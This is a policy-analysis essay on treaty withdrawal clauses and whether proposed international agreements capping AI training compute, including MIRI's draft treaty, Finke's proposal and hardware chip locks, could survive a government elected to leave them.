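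A public debate can give opponents an audience. German-speaking social media users mostly ignored the compact until mid-September 2018, and a parliamentary debate in July might have started the campaign there two months sooner. Legislators may also commit themselves publicly to demands that the other side will never accept. Involving a few legislators without a public debate can reduce both problems. In 1985 the US Senate set up a bipartisan group to observe the arms talks in Geneva, and three years later the Senate approved the INF Treaty almost unanimously. The treaty was also popular for other reasons, so the observer group does not fully explain the vote.

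Avoiding a legislative debate makes more sense for an agreement that would otherwise get little attention. A channel for reporting AI incidents might go unnoticed for years, and a parliamentary debate could needlessly turn it into a party dispute. A limit on AI training, by contrast, would have rich opponents and heavy press coverage as soon as a draft leaked. Because the public argument would start early whatever the government did, the government would do better to present its case to the legislature while the text could still change.

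## Which exit clauses hold up when a government wants to leave?

Exit clauses can delay or discourage withdrawal from a treaty, or offer a government something short of it, but they cannot stop a government determined to leave. Negotiators have six main devices: notice periods, minimum periods of membership, fixed terms, escape clauses, scheduled reviews, and survival clauses, which keep some obligations in force for a set time after a party has left. Most of these are much better at helping a government that wants to stay despite pressure at home than at restraining one that won office by promising to leave.

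### Why treaties include a way out

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A state that can leave if a treaty turns out badly is more willing to join, and may accept more demanding obligations. But an easy exit also tempts governments to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this have less reason to spend money on complying. A clause that makes leaving very hard may keep states from joining, or lead members to break the treaty when it becomes more burdensome.

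Omitting an exit clause from a treaty does not stop states from leaving. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. None of the three organizations had a withdrawal clause at the time. All these states returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped participating. Helfer infers that ruling out withdrawal may be a poor way to promote cooperation.

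The conditions in an exit clause still have some legal force. A state that ignores them remains a party and may be in breach (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). The other members may then have the right to suspend their own obligations. If the state follows the procedure, its withdrawal is not a breach.

Exit rights are especially valuable to states that expect to lose votes. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, examines international organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and finds exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that need unanimity. The Eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 wanted a right to leave because they expected to lose votes. Britain, a much larger member, was the one that used it, and Daßler and colleagues think the clause probably made Brexit easier. Members of an AI body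 that could lower a training threshold by majority vote would also demand a right to leave.

### What negotiators usually choose

For *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau examined a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that they found exit clauses in 60%, including almost all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. The usual notice period was six or twelve months. Most of the sampled treaties were bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in multilateral ones.

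The length of the delay depends partly on the problem the treaty has to solve. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods where each party would gain by cheating while the others complied. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) summarizes later work in which Koremenos found longer minimum periods of membership where the main worry was that a government would later go back on its own promise. The first problem is also the main difficulty with a limit on AI training, and the risk of domestic backlash adds the second.

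Long notice periods do not seem to deter states from signing treaties. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) used data on 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. States also preferred types of exit clause they had accepted before, perhaps because the same officials advise on one treaty after another. Signing an environmental agreement often requires little of a government, so this is only weak evidence that states would accept long notice periods in an AI treaty.

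### Notice periods and elections

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, a state can revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the withdrawal takes effect. If a government that opposes the treaty gives notice during a 48-month term, the next government can therefore cancel the exit, provided it takes office before that date.

| Notice period | Exit takes effect if notice comes on the first day | Months outside before the next term | Latest notice that gets the state out within the term | Can voters reverse the exit first? |
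|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 4 | 44 | Month 44 | Only if the government waits until its last four months |
| 12 months | Month 12 | 36 | Month 36 | Only if the government waits until its last year |
| 48 months | Month 48 | None | None | Yes, by electing a government that revokes the notice |

The four-month notice period that Finke proposes for AI gives the other members a warning but gives voters almost no say. A 12-month period protects an agreement only from a government that gives notice late in its term. A 48-month period lets voters decide, but leaves the next government very little time to act on their decision. If a government gave notice two days after taking office, its successor would have two days to revoke it. A few extra months would solve this.

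A notice period can give a new government time to reverse an exit, as it did in The Gambia. In November 2016 the government gave a year's notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. President Yahya Jammeh lost an election the next month, and his successor, Adama Barrow, canceled the withdrawal in February 2017.

A decision to withdraw can survive a change of government during the notice period. In 1975 Gerald Ford's administration gave the International Labour Organization the required two years' notice. Jimmy Carter, from the other party, took office with more than nine months of the period left and let the withdrawal go ahead. American labor groups had pushed for it and were an important part of Carter's coalition.

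A long notice period also has drawbacks for the states that stay, which must keep complying while the departing state prepares to operate outside the treaty. Under a limit on AI training, the other pivotal state might give notice too as a precaution, and both governments might then find it hard to back down. Meanwhile, the departing government can stop cooperating on anything the treaty leaves voluntary, as the United States did while it waited to leave the Paris Agreement.

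### Minimum membership and fixed terms

A minimum period of membership protects an agreement while it is new. Suppose that, as in the Paris Agreement, a state must belong for 36 months before it can give notice, and must then wait another 12 months to leave. If the treaty enters into force the day before a hostile government takes office, that government cannot leave until the end of its four-year term. If the treaty is already two years old when the government takes office, it can leave 24 months into its term. Once the treaty is three years old, only the 12 months' notice remains. The rule therefore works best for an agreement concluded just before an election, which is also when opponents can most easily accuse the old government of binding the new one.

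Many agreements instead last for a fixed term. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, finds that the typical agreement has an end date, as do more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. A hostile government can let such an agreement expire. Finke warns that an end date would also give opponents of an AI limit a deadline to organize around, and that companies expecting the limit to lapse would prepare in advance for larger training runs.

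Much depends on whether a treaty continues or ends if nobody acts. New START ended because it could not be extended again and nobody replaced it. Some investment treaties instead continue by default. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit terms of 2,536 treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. The strictest let a state leave only during a specified window and renew automatically if the state misses it.

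If an agreement allowed withdrawal only at a single moment every ten years, a government with a four-year term would have only a 40% chance of being in office at that moment. Most governments hostile to the agreement would never be able to leave lawfully. But one that could leave could expect intense lobbying, and its partners would know years in advance when it might withdraw.

These terms affect when states leave more clearly than whether they leave. In September 2012 South Africa announced that it would not renew its investment treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, but the treaty's timetable kept it in force until March 2013. Between 1995 and 2021, governments unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties, and India ended 75 of them. Huikuri and Shim do not claim that treaties with easy exits end more often, so their data do not prove that strict terms prevent withdrawal.

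Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 1968 to decide whether to extend it 25 years after it entered into force. In 1995 they made it permanent. States that were unwilling to commit permanently at the start could commit for 25 years, and by the end of that period most had organized their policies around the treaty. An AI agreement could start the same way, though 25 years would be a very long first term for a technology that changes every few months.

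Negotiators can also make the treaty end for everyone if a particular state leaves. Helfer cites a legal commentary that assumes a treaty would end this way if it had needed a specific state's ratification to enter into force and that state later withdrew. With such a rule in an AI agreement, a president would know that leaving would also end the limits on China. But the remaining members could not keep the agreement going until that president's successor rejoined.

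### Paying to break the rules for a while

An escape clause lets a party suspend some obligations without leaving the agreement. In the sample used in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), only 19% of agreements have one, while 70% have a withdrawal provision. Escape clauses are common in trade agreements, where a sudden rise in imports can create strong pressure to protect an industry.

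Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled two countries that both benefit from low trade barriers. In some years, domestic pressure strongly tempts a government to raise them. Without an escape clause, it must resist or break the agreement, and a breach can end cooperation for good. An escape clause lets it break the rules openly, accept a penalty and return the following year. The penalty may be compensating the other country or accepting equal trade barriers in return.

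An invented example shows why it matters how much a government gives up by using an exit clause. Suppose future cooperation is worth 10 points to a government, which it loses if it quits. Breaking the rules gains it 2 points in a normal year, 6 in a hard year and 14 in a crisis.

| Year | Gain from breaking the rules | No escape clause | Escape costs 1 | Escape costs 8 | Escape costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
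| Normal | 2 | Complies | Escapes | Complies | Complies |
| Hard | 6 | Complies | Escapes | Complies | Complies |
| Crisis | 14 | Quits | Escapes | Escapes, then returns | Quits |

In the crisis, complying is worth 10 points to the government and quitting is worth 14. Using an escape clause with a penalty of 8 is worth 16, because the government gains 14, loses 8 and keeps the 10 points of future cooperation. If the penalty is 12, using the clause is worth less than quitting, so the government quits. If the penalty is 1, the government uses the clause every year, and the agreement achieves little. The best penalty is high enough to discourage routine use but lower than the 10 points the government keeps by staying.

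The government pays because doing so preserves its place in the agreement, so nobody has to force it to. The international organization only needs to confirm the payment and tell the other members.

Trade practice fits the prediction that governments use escape provisions more often when the penalty for using them is smaller. The main escape clause in the postwar trade rules required a country that used it to compensate its partners or face retaliation. Duties on unfairly cheap imports required no compensation, and governments used them more than two thousand times in about three decades. But Rosendorff and Milner offer such examples as illustrations and do not test whether agreements with escape clauses last longer.

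The model also assumes that the pressure is temporary, but a government elected to leave may value future cooperation much less than its predecessor did. Suppose it values that cooperation at 3 points instead of 10. In a hard year, it gets 3 points from complying, 6 from quitting and only 1 from using an escape clause with a penalty of 8, so it quits. A penalty below 3 would keep it in the agreement, but the friendlier government would then also use the clause in every hard year. An escape clause is therefore better at helping a willing government withstand its critics than at keeping in a government that agrees with them.

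If a country used an escape clause to suspend a limit on AI training for a year, it would keep any model it trained during that year. The other side would probably want to train a similar model before it accepted the country's return.

### Can a scheduled review replace an exit?

A scheduled review lets members propose changes at known dates, and the treaty continues whether or not they agree. A dissatisfied government then has a reason to wait and, if it wins a concession, something to show voters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews by all members instead of separate concessions to whichever state is threatening to leave. They also recommend giving states ways to make temporary adjustments.

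A review helps only if members are willing to change something. Japan left the International Whaling Commission after repeatedly trying and failing to change the commission's ban on commercial whaling. A government that objects to any outside limit on its companies won't be satisfied by a better-drafted limit, and it may use the review to announce its exit to a large audience.

### The Energy Charter Treaty's twenty-year clause

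The best-known test of a survival clause comes from the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investment in energy, including coal, oil and gas, and lets investors take governments to arbitration. A member can give notice after five years and leaves a year later. But under the survival clause, the treaty continues to protect existing investments for another 20 years.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016. The British company Rockhopper then brought a claim over an offshore oil project that Italy had refused to allow, and in 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest. A review panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, but by then Italy had spent years defending a case under a treaty it had left.

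Other countries left despite the prospect of such claims. In late 2022 several European governments, including France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, announced that they would leave, mostly because they thought the treaty obstructed climate policy. The first of these exits took effect in December 2023. Britain followed in April 2025 and the EU that June.

Members had meanwhile negotiated a reform under which the EU and Britain could end protection for most existing fossil fuel investments after about ten years. If the reform took effect, a government that stayed and adopted it would be free of investors' claims over those investments sooner than one that left. The European Commission initially urged EU members to support the reform partly for this reason. Many governments still preferred to leave, because some doubted that the reform would ever take effect and leaving was much easier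 to explain to voters.

The survival clause may even have led governments to leave sooner. It protects investments made before the exit for 20 years, so each additional year of membership could add new protected projects. The clause was meant to reassure investors, but campaigners also used it as evidence that the treaty had taken climate policy out of voters' hands, and this was one of their better arguments.

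EU governments then tried to cancel the survival clause among themselves. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2021 that investors from one EU country could not use the treaty's arbitration system against another. In June 2024 the EU and every member except Hungary declared that the clause did not apply between them, and prepared a separate agreement to confirm this. That agreement cannot bind countries that have not joined it, so Japanese or Swiss investors can still rely on the clause. Many arbitration tribunals had already rejected the EU's legal argument, and lawyers dispute whether governments can take back protection that investors had when they invested.

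This case shows that a 20-year clause can fail to prevent a wave of exits and still have force afterward, though it cannot show how many governments stayed in because of the clause. The clause has force because companies with money at stake can start a case without any government's help and may be able to seize a losing state's assets abroad. A survival clause that required a country to keep admitting AI inspectors would have no such claimants unless the treaty created them, and it would depend largely on the cooperation of the government that had just left.

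### Should voters have to wait?

Voters who elect a government on a promise to leave a treaty can reasonably expect it to leave. A clause that binds a country for 20 years spans five four-year terms and applies to people who were children when their government signed. If voters have no lawful way to change a policy, they have good reason to feel that elections matter less, and the objection that the treaty undermines national sovereignty becomes largely true. Giving countries a credible way to leave answers that objection in advance.

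Delaying withdrawal is easier to defend than prohibiting it. Many democracies make important decisions harder to reverse than ordinary ones. In Sweden, for instance, parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. A notice period slightly longer than an electoral term has a similar effect, because the decision to leave must survive another election before it takes effect. A notice period that long is reasonable for an agreement that limits AI training, but excessive for one that requires reporting AI incidents.

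Huikuri and Shim found that democracies that invest abroad usually accept easier exits in treaties with other democracies, because they know their own policies may change. They ask autocracies for longer commitments. The terms apply equally to both sides, so if the United States wanted to hold China to an AI agreement for a long time, it would have to accept the same restriction on its next president.

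Supporters of strict rules can cite von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that states leave more authoritative organizations no more often than others. But the finding is disputed, and it concerns an organization's powers over its members, not how hard it is to leave. An AI treaty could combine strong inspections with a fairly ordinary exit clause, and the finding gives no reason to think that a 20-year clause would make the treaty safer.

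## Would the exit rules proposed for AI treaties survive a hostile government?

Researchers have written far more about how to limit frontier AI than about how a state might withdraw from an agreement to do so. The two proposals that cover withdrawal in detail are nearly opposite. One would make a departing state give up its AI chips, while the other would let it leave after four months.

### Leaving the treaty but not the limit

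In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for the United States, China and any country that joins them. MIRI expects superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations until the danger has passed, which could take decades. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus.

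The treaty has no end date. A member can leave by giving 12 months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, the usual formula in nuclear arms control. During those months it must help the other members ensure that it cannot build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If credible evidence later shows that it is working toward superintelligence, and sanctions and other pressure fail, the members may sabotage its projects, seize its chips or attack its data centers.

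Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in past treaties. In effect, the limit would still bind a state that left the treaty. The United States could leave lawfully only by giving up most of the computing power its AI industry runs on. No president elected on a promise to free that industry would do so, which would leave a choice between staying in the treaty and breaking it.

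A U.S. president who broke the treaty would be hard to stop. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites need the Council's consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection of its own data centers. China could attack those data centers without the Council's permission, because the Council reviews such actions only afterward. But attacking a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, so the threat is hard to believe. The countries in the draft's historical examples, such as Iraq, Iran and North Korea, were all far weaker than the United States, yet the penalties did not stop North Korea's nuclear program.

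*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same exit article. Its drafters wrote that they were "not well-versed in international law" and meant the text as an illustration. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the 12 months and the duty to cooperate, under the name "orderly withdrawal".

### A fixed term, then new conditions

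Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have capped training compute, and asks when they should raise the cap. The paper calls a trigger for raising it a relaxation condition and judges the candidates by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether the trigger shows that the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper. The others are how much sovereignty it leaves to the members, whether all members can verify that it has occurred, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. These are the grades on the first three criteria.

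| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty preserved | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal in extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded |

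Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Someone would have to judge progress on both, and a government that worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI might reject an expert council's verdict as an intrusion. Other conditions for raising the cap could be manipulated. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause AI incidents on purpose. If raising the cap required a particular state to join a global project, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

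Finke therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions. The governments would then accept these conditions, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Meanwhile, any state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

This plan partly answers the sovereignty objection by leaving the main decisions with governments, but it is also easy to defeat. Every five-year period includes a US presidential election, and the winner may have campaigned against the cap. That president could reject the proposed conditions and the extension without withdrawing.

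The provisions listed for the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend do not include a withdrawal clause. If governments adopted the treaty without one, the default rule would apply, and members might have no right to leave. But a hostile government could remain a member and still make the treaty ineffective. If the national AI safety institutes called for a pause, each state would enforce it on its own developers. The most sensitive tests need security clearances and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other members would then have to trust the American institute's verdict on American models, even after a new president had replaced its director.

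### Four months or twelve?

To choose a notice period, Finke imagined a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data center for them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country, so Finke based the notice period on the record construction time of around four months rather than the 12-month build time of the fastest planned gigawatt data center. That is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements used for comparison. If the outsider also needs four months, a member that gives notice when construction starts can begin training no later than the outsider. With 12 months' notice, the member could start eight months after the outsider.

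Scher and colleagues worry more about the country that leaves, because others may follow if it withdraws to race toward superintelligence. They want barriers to withdrawal and enough time to neutralize that country's chips.

The choice between the two periods depends mainly on whether members can prevent, or at least predict, rapid growth in outsiders' computing power. Finke's four-month figure explicitly rests on the assumption that they cannot. MIRI argues that they largely can, because the supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips, TSMC makes almost all of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest transistors. If China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the agreement, outsiders would find it almost impossible to make competitive chips,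 and their existing chips would gradually wear out.

MIRI's view is the more plausible one while both pivotal states are members, but it weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, an outsider would need one twenty-seventh as much after three years. This is why their draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which many governments would find even harder to accept than the cap.

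Governments also change their minds about withholding chips. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). A coalition that relied on chip controls would need every later US president to keep them.

A government might also leave to keep an election promise, a case that neither argument about notice covers. It could use the four-month exit even if no outsider were catching up, because each state decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. A treaty could instead allow a short notice period when inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to the cap, and require a longer one in all other cases. Members would then have to accept the inspectors' judgment on a matter of national security,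 which states have refused to do in arms control.

Finke would recommend leaving out a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, was relatively successful. That treaty is a weak precedent because any member could end it with two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years, and Japan did so.

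### Can hardware hold a state to its promise?

Every rule described so far depends on the cooperation of a government that wants to leave. Scher and colleagues mention three material barriers that don't require such cooperation, but they left all three out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or members could put key data centers in third countries, which could confiscate the equipment if its owner left the treaty.

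Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examined a version of the second idea. Each AI chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that enforced agreed rules, for example by refusing to train a model above the cap. The chip would accept new rules only if all the major members had signed them cryptographically. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would then lock unless the rules had been updated or extended. Extending the old rules could require fewer signatures than changing them, so that no single state could lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

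No government could then abandon the cap overnight. It could still leave gradually by making unlocked chips, but other governments would have time to react, and no country yet has its own complete supply chain for the most advanced chips.

In the worst case, one state secretly finds a way around the locks, frees its own chips, and then refuses to sign any change that would free its rivals'. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make the locks unacceptable to many key states. They expect more stability in most circumstances from an agreement that only verifies how chips are used. Either side could still break the rules, but the other could respond as soon as it noticed.

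Their reasoning rests on a simple model with two rival states. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one leaves, both race, and a state that loses the race or suffers a catastrophe gets 0. A state stays if:

**value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning if it leaves first < 1**

The first and last rows of the table follow Aarne and Petrie's examples. The middle two apply the formula to invented successors.

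| Government | Value of winning | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Stays if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the agreement | 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| Values winning more | 2 | 10% | 56% |
| Values winning more and doubts the danger | 2 | 2% | 51% |
| Values winning more but fears a catastrophe | 2 | 33% | 75% |

The model treats each state's values as fixed, but an election can change them in a day. Good verification lets the other side respond quickly, which can only bring the chance of winning down toward 50%. That is more than enough to keep the first government in the agreement, but probably not the third, especially if the country already had a lead. Making the agreement more valuable would help somewhat. If staying were worth 1.2 instead of 1, the third government would stay up to a 61% chance of winning. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better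 than extinction, and a government that thought losing was better would be more willing to race.

Chip locks of this kind were not ready in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that early versions may have to compromise on security and handle only fairly simple rules. Scher and colleagues write that current technology probably has flaws that would let owners get around remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site, or the chips would have to stay off, until better devices existed. Scholefield and colleagues rank hardware-based methods as the least feasible of the four types of verification they compare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries that produce advanced chips could jointly require such features, and likens shared control to "distributing a veto". It also expects development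 to take time. Meanwhile, the chips already in use would have no locks.

Foreign hosting needs no new technology, but it raises security concerns. In 2025 the Trump administration backed deals for large AI data centers in the Gulf. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported concern in Washington that China could gain access to American chips through Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that the host countries might try to seize control of the chips. Under an AI treaty, the chips would be placed abroad so that the host could seize them, and opponents could attack the treaty on those grounds without misrepresenting it.

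A ban on selling new chips to any state that leaves would work unevenly. It might restrain China for some years, though Fudan University recounts that Trump said in May 2026 that China had chosen not to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own. The ban would put the same pressure on the United States only if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands sided with China against the country they depend on for their security, which they would almost certainly refuse to do. It would therefore be weakest against the United States, the pivotal state where an election is most likely to bring a hostile government to power, and China would have good reason to object to that before signing.

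### One election, three agreements

Suppose a cap on AI training is already in force when Americans elect a president who has promised to leave it. The president takes office on 20 January 2029, with the United States still about seven months ahead of China in AI. The table follows invented events over the next 12 months under three kinds of agreement.

| | Leaders' statement | Ratified treaty with 12 months' notice | Treaty with chip locks and shared benefits |
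|---|---|---|---|
| First week | The president renounces it, and US companies prepare larger training runs | The president gives notice, but the cap still applies | The president gives notice, and the chips still enforce the cap |
| Month 3 | China has dropped its limit too | Both countries are building data centers, and China may also have given notice | The chips' current rules expire, and both governments must sign new ones |
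| Month 12 | Both have models well above the old cap | The United States is free to start larger runs | The United States is legally out, but most of its chips are still locked |

The leaders' statement might fail even before the inauguration. China would have followed the campaign, and without inspectors in American data centers it could not tell whether companies had started early, so it would have little reason to wait for an announcement. A later president could quickly sign a new statement, but by then both countries would have the new models.

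The ratified treaty gives the two governments a year to bargain while inspectors remain in place. The president might settle for a higher cap and present it as a victory, much as Trump did with the postal union. But a cap on training does not stop a country from buying chips or building data centers. The United States could build three large data centers in succession, at four months each, before its withdrawal took effect. If China gave notice in March 2029 as a precaution, it would be free of the treaty only two months after the United States. The midterm elections, in November 2030, would come too late for voters to intervene.

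Under the third agreement, the crisis comes in April 2029, when the chips need new signatures. If China refused to sign, American AI chips would lock, including those that run services for banks and hospitals, and Washington could lock China's chips in the same way. Both governments would therefore probably sign, and the cap would hold for another three months. A third signatory such as the EU would make this safer if any two of the three could extend the old rules, because neither rival could then lock the other's chips alone.

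The president could still order unlocked chips or tell engineers to break the locks. New chips would take time and need foreign suppliers. Breaking the locks could give the United States a sudden advantage, which China might treat as an emergency. If the treaty also contained Scher and colleagues' exit article, the president would have to disable the country's large chip clusters by January 2030. The president would refuse, and the dispute about withdrawal would become a security crisis.

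The locks keep the cap in place longest, but they give the president a better argument than any opponent of the migration compact had, because a foreign government really would have a say over whether American computers worked. The shared benefits might do more to change the president's mind. For example, if American companies could sell AI services freely in member countries only while the United States remained a member, some of them would lobby to stay.

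### Would anyone sign a treaty that is so hard to leave?

Exit barriers strong enough to keep a hostile government in a treaty also give a friendly government a reason not to join. Limits on chip access have already met similar resistance. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped AI chip exports to most countries, a rule the Trump administration later rescinded. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the caps would encourage countries such as India, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia to turn to open-source AI, with China as its leading supplier.

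MIRI replies that an agreement can work without every country. Members could offer newcomers access to supervised computing clusters, technical help and help with monitoring costs, and could ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. This is a good answer for small states, most of which could not train frontier models without the coalition's chips, but it does not help much with the pivotal states. The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power, so access to a shared cluster would give it little reason to stay.

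A second reply appeals to the danger itself. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but think leaders would find it if they understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. Aarne and Petrie add that governments convinced AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology would impose strict oversight anyway, and that a shared system could be more transparent and protect privacy better. These arguments explain why a government might sign, but its successor may have won office by denying that the danger is real. Barriers to exit matter most under such a government, and neither argument would persuade it to respect them.

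Aarne and Petrie also propose safeguards against abuse. The locks would apply only to specialized AI chips and never to personal devices, small clusters might always be free to run anything, and rules could change only with the consent of all the major members. The first two safeguards should reassure ordinary users and universities. But the consent rule gives a foreign government its veto, so it cannot reassure voters who object to that veto.

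MIRI would approach the treaty in stages. The two governments would first make simple joint promises and track their own chips, then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that both could verify. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Going slowly gives officials and voters time to get used to cooperation, and engineers time to test verification before anyone depends on it. But each stage could easily outlast a presidential term, and before the last one, a new president could end the process just by announcing it.

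Verification without locks would be easier to accept because it gives no foreign government a switch, and a state that refuses an inspection loses only its partners' trust. Quick detection also reduces the advantage of leaving first. That could be enough to prevent withdrawal by a president who dislikes the cap but fears a race, though not by one who expects to win the race and sees little danger in it.
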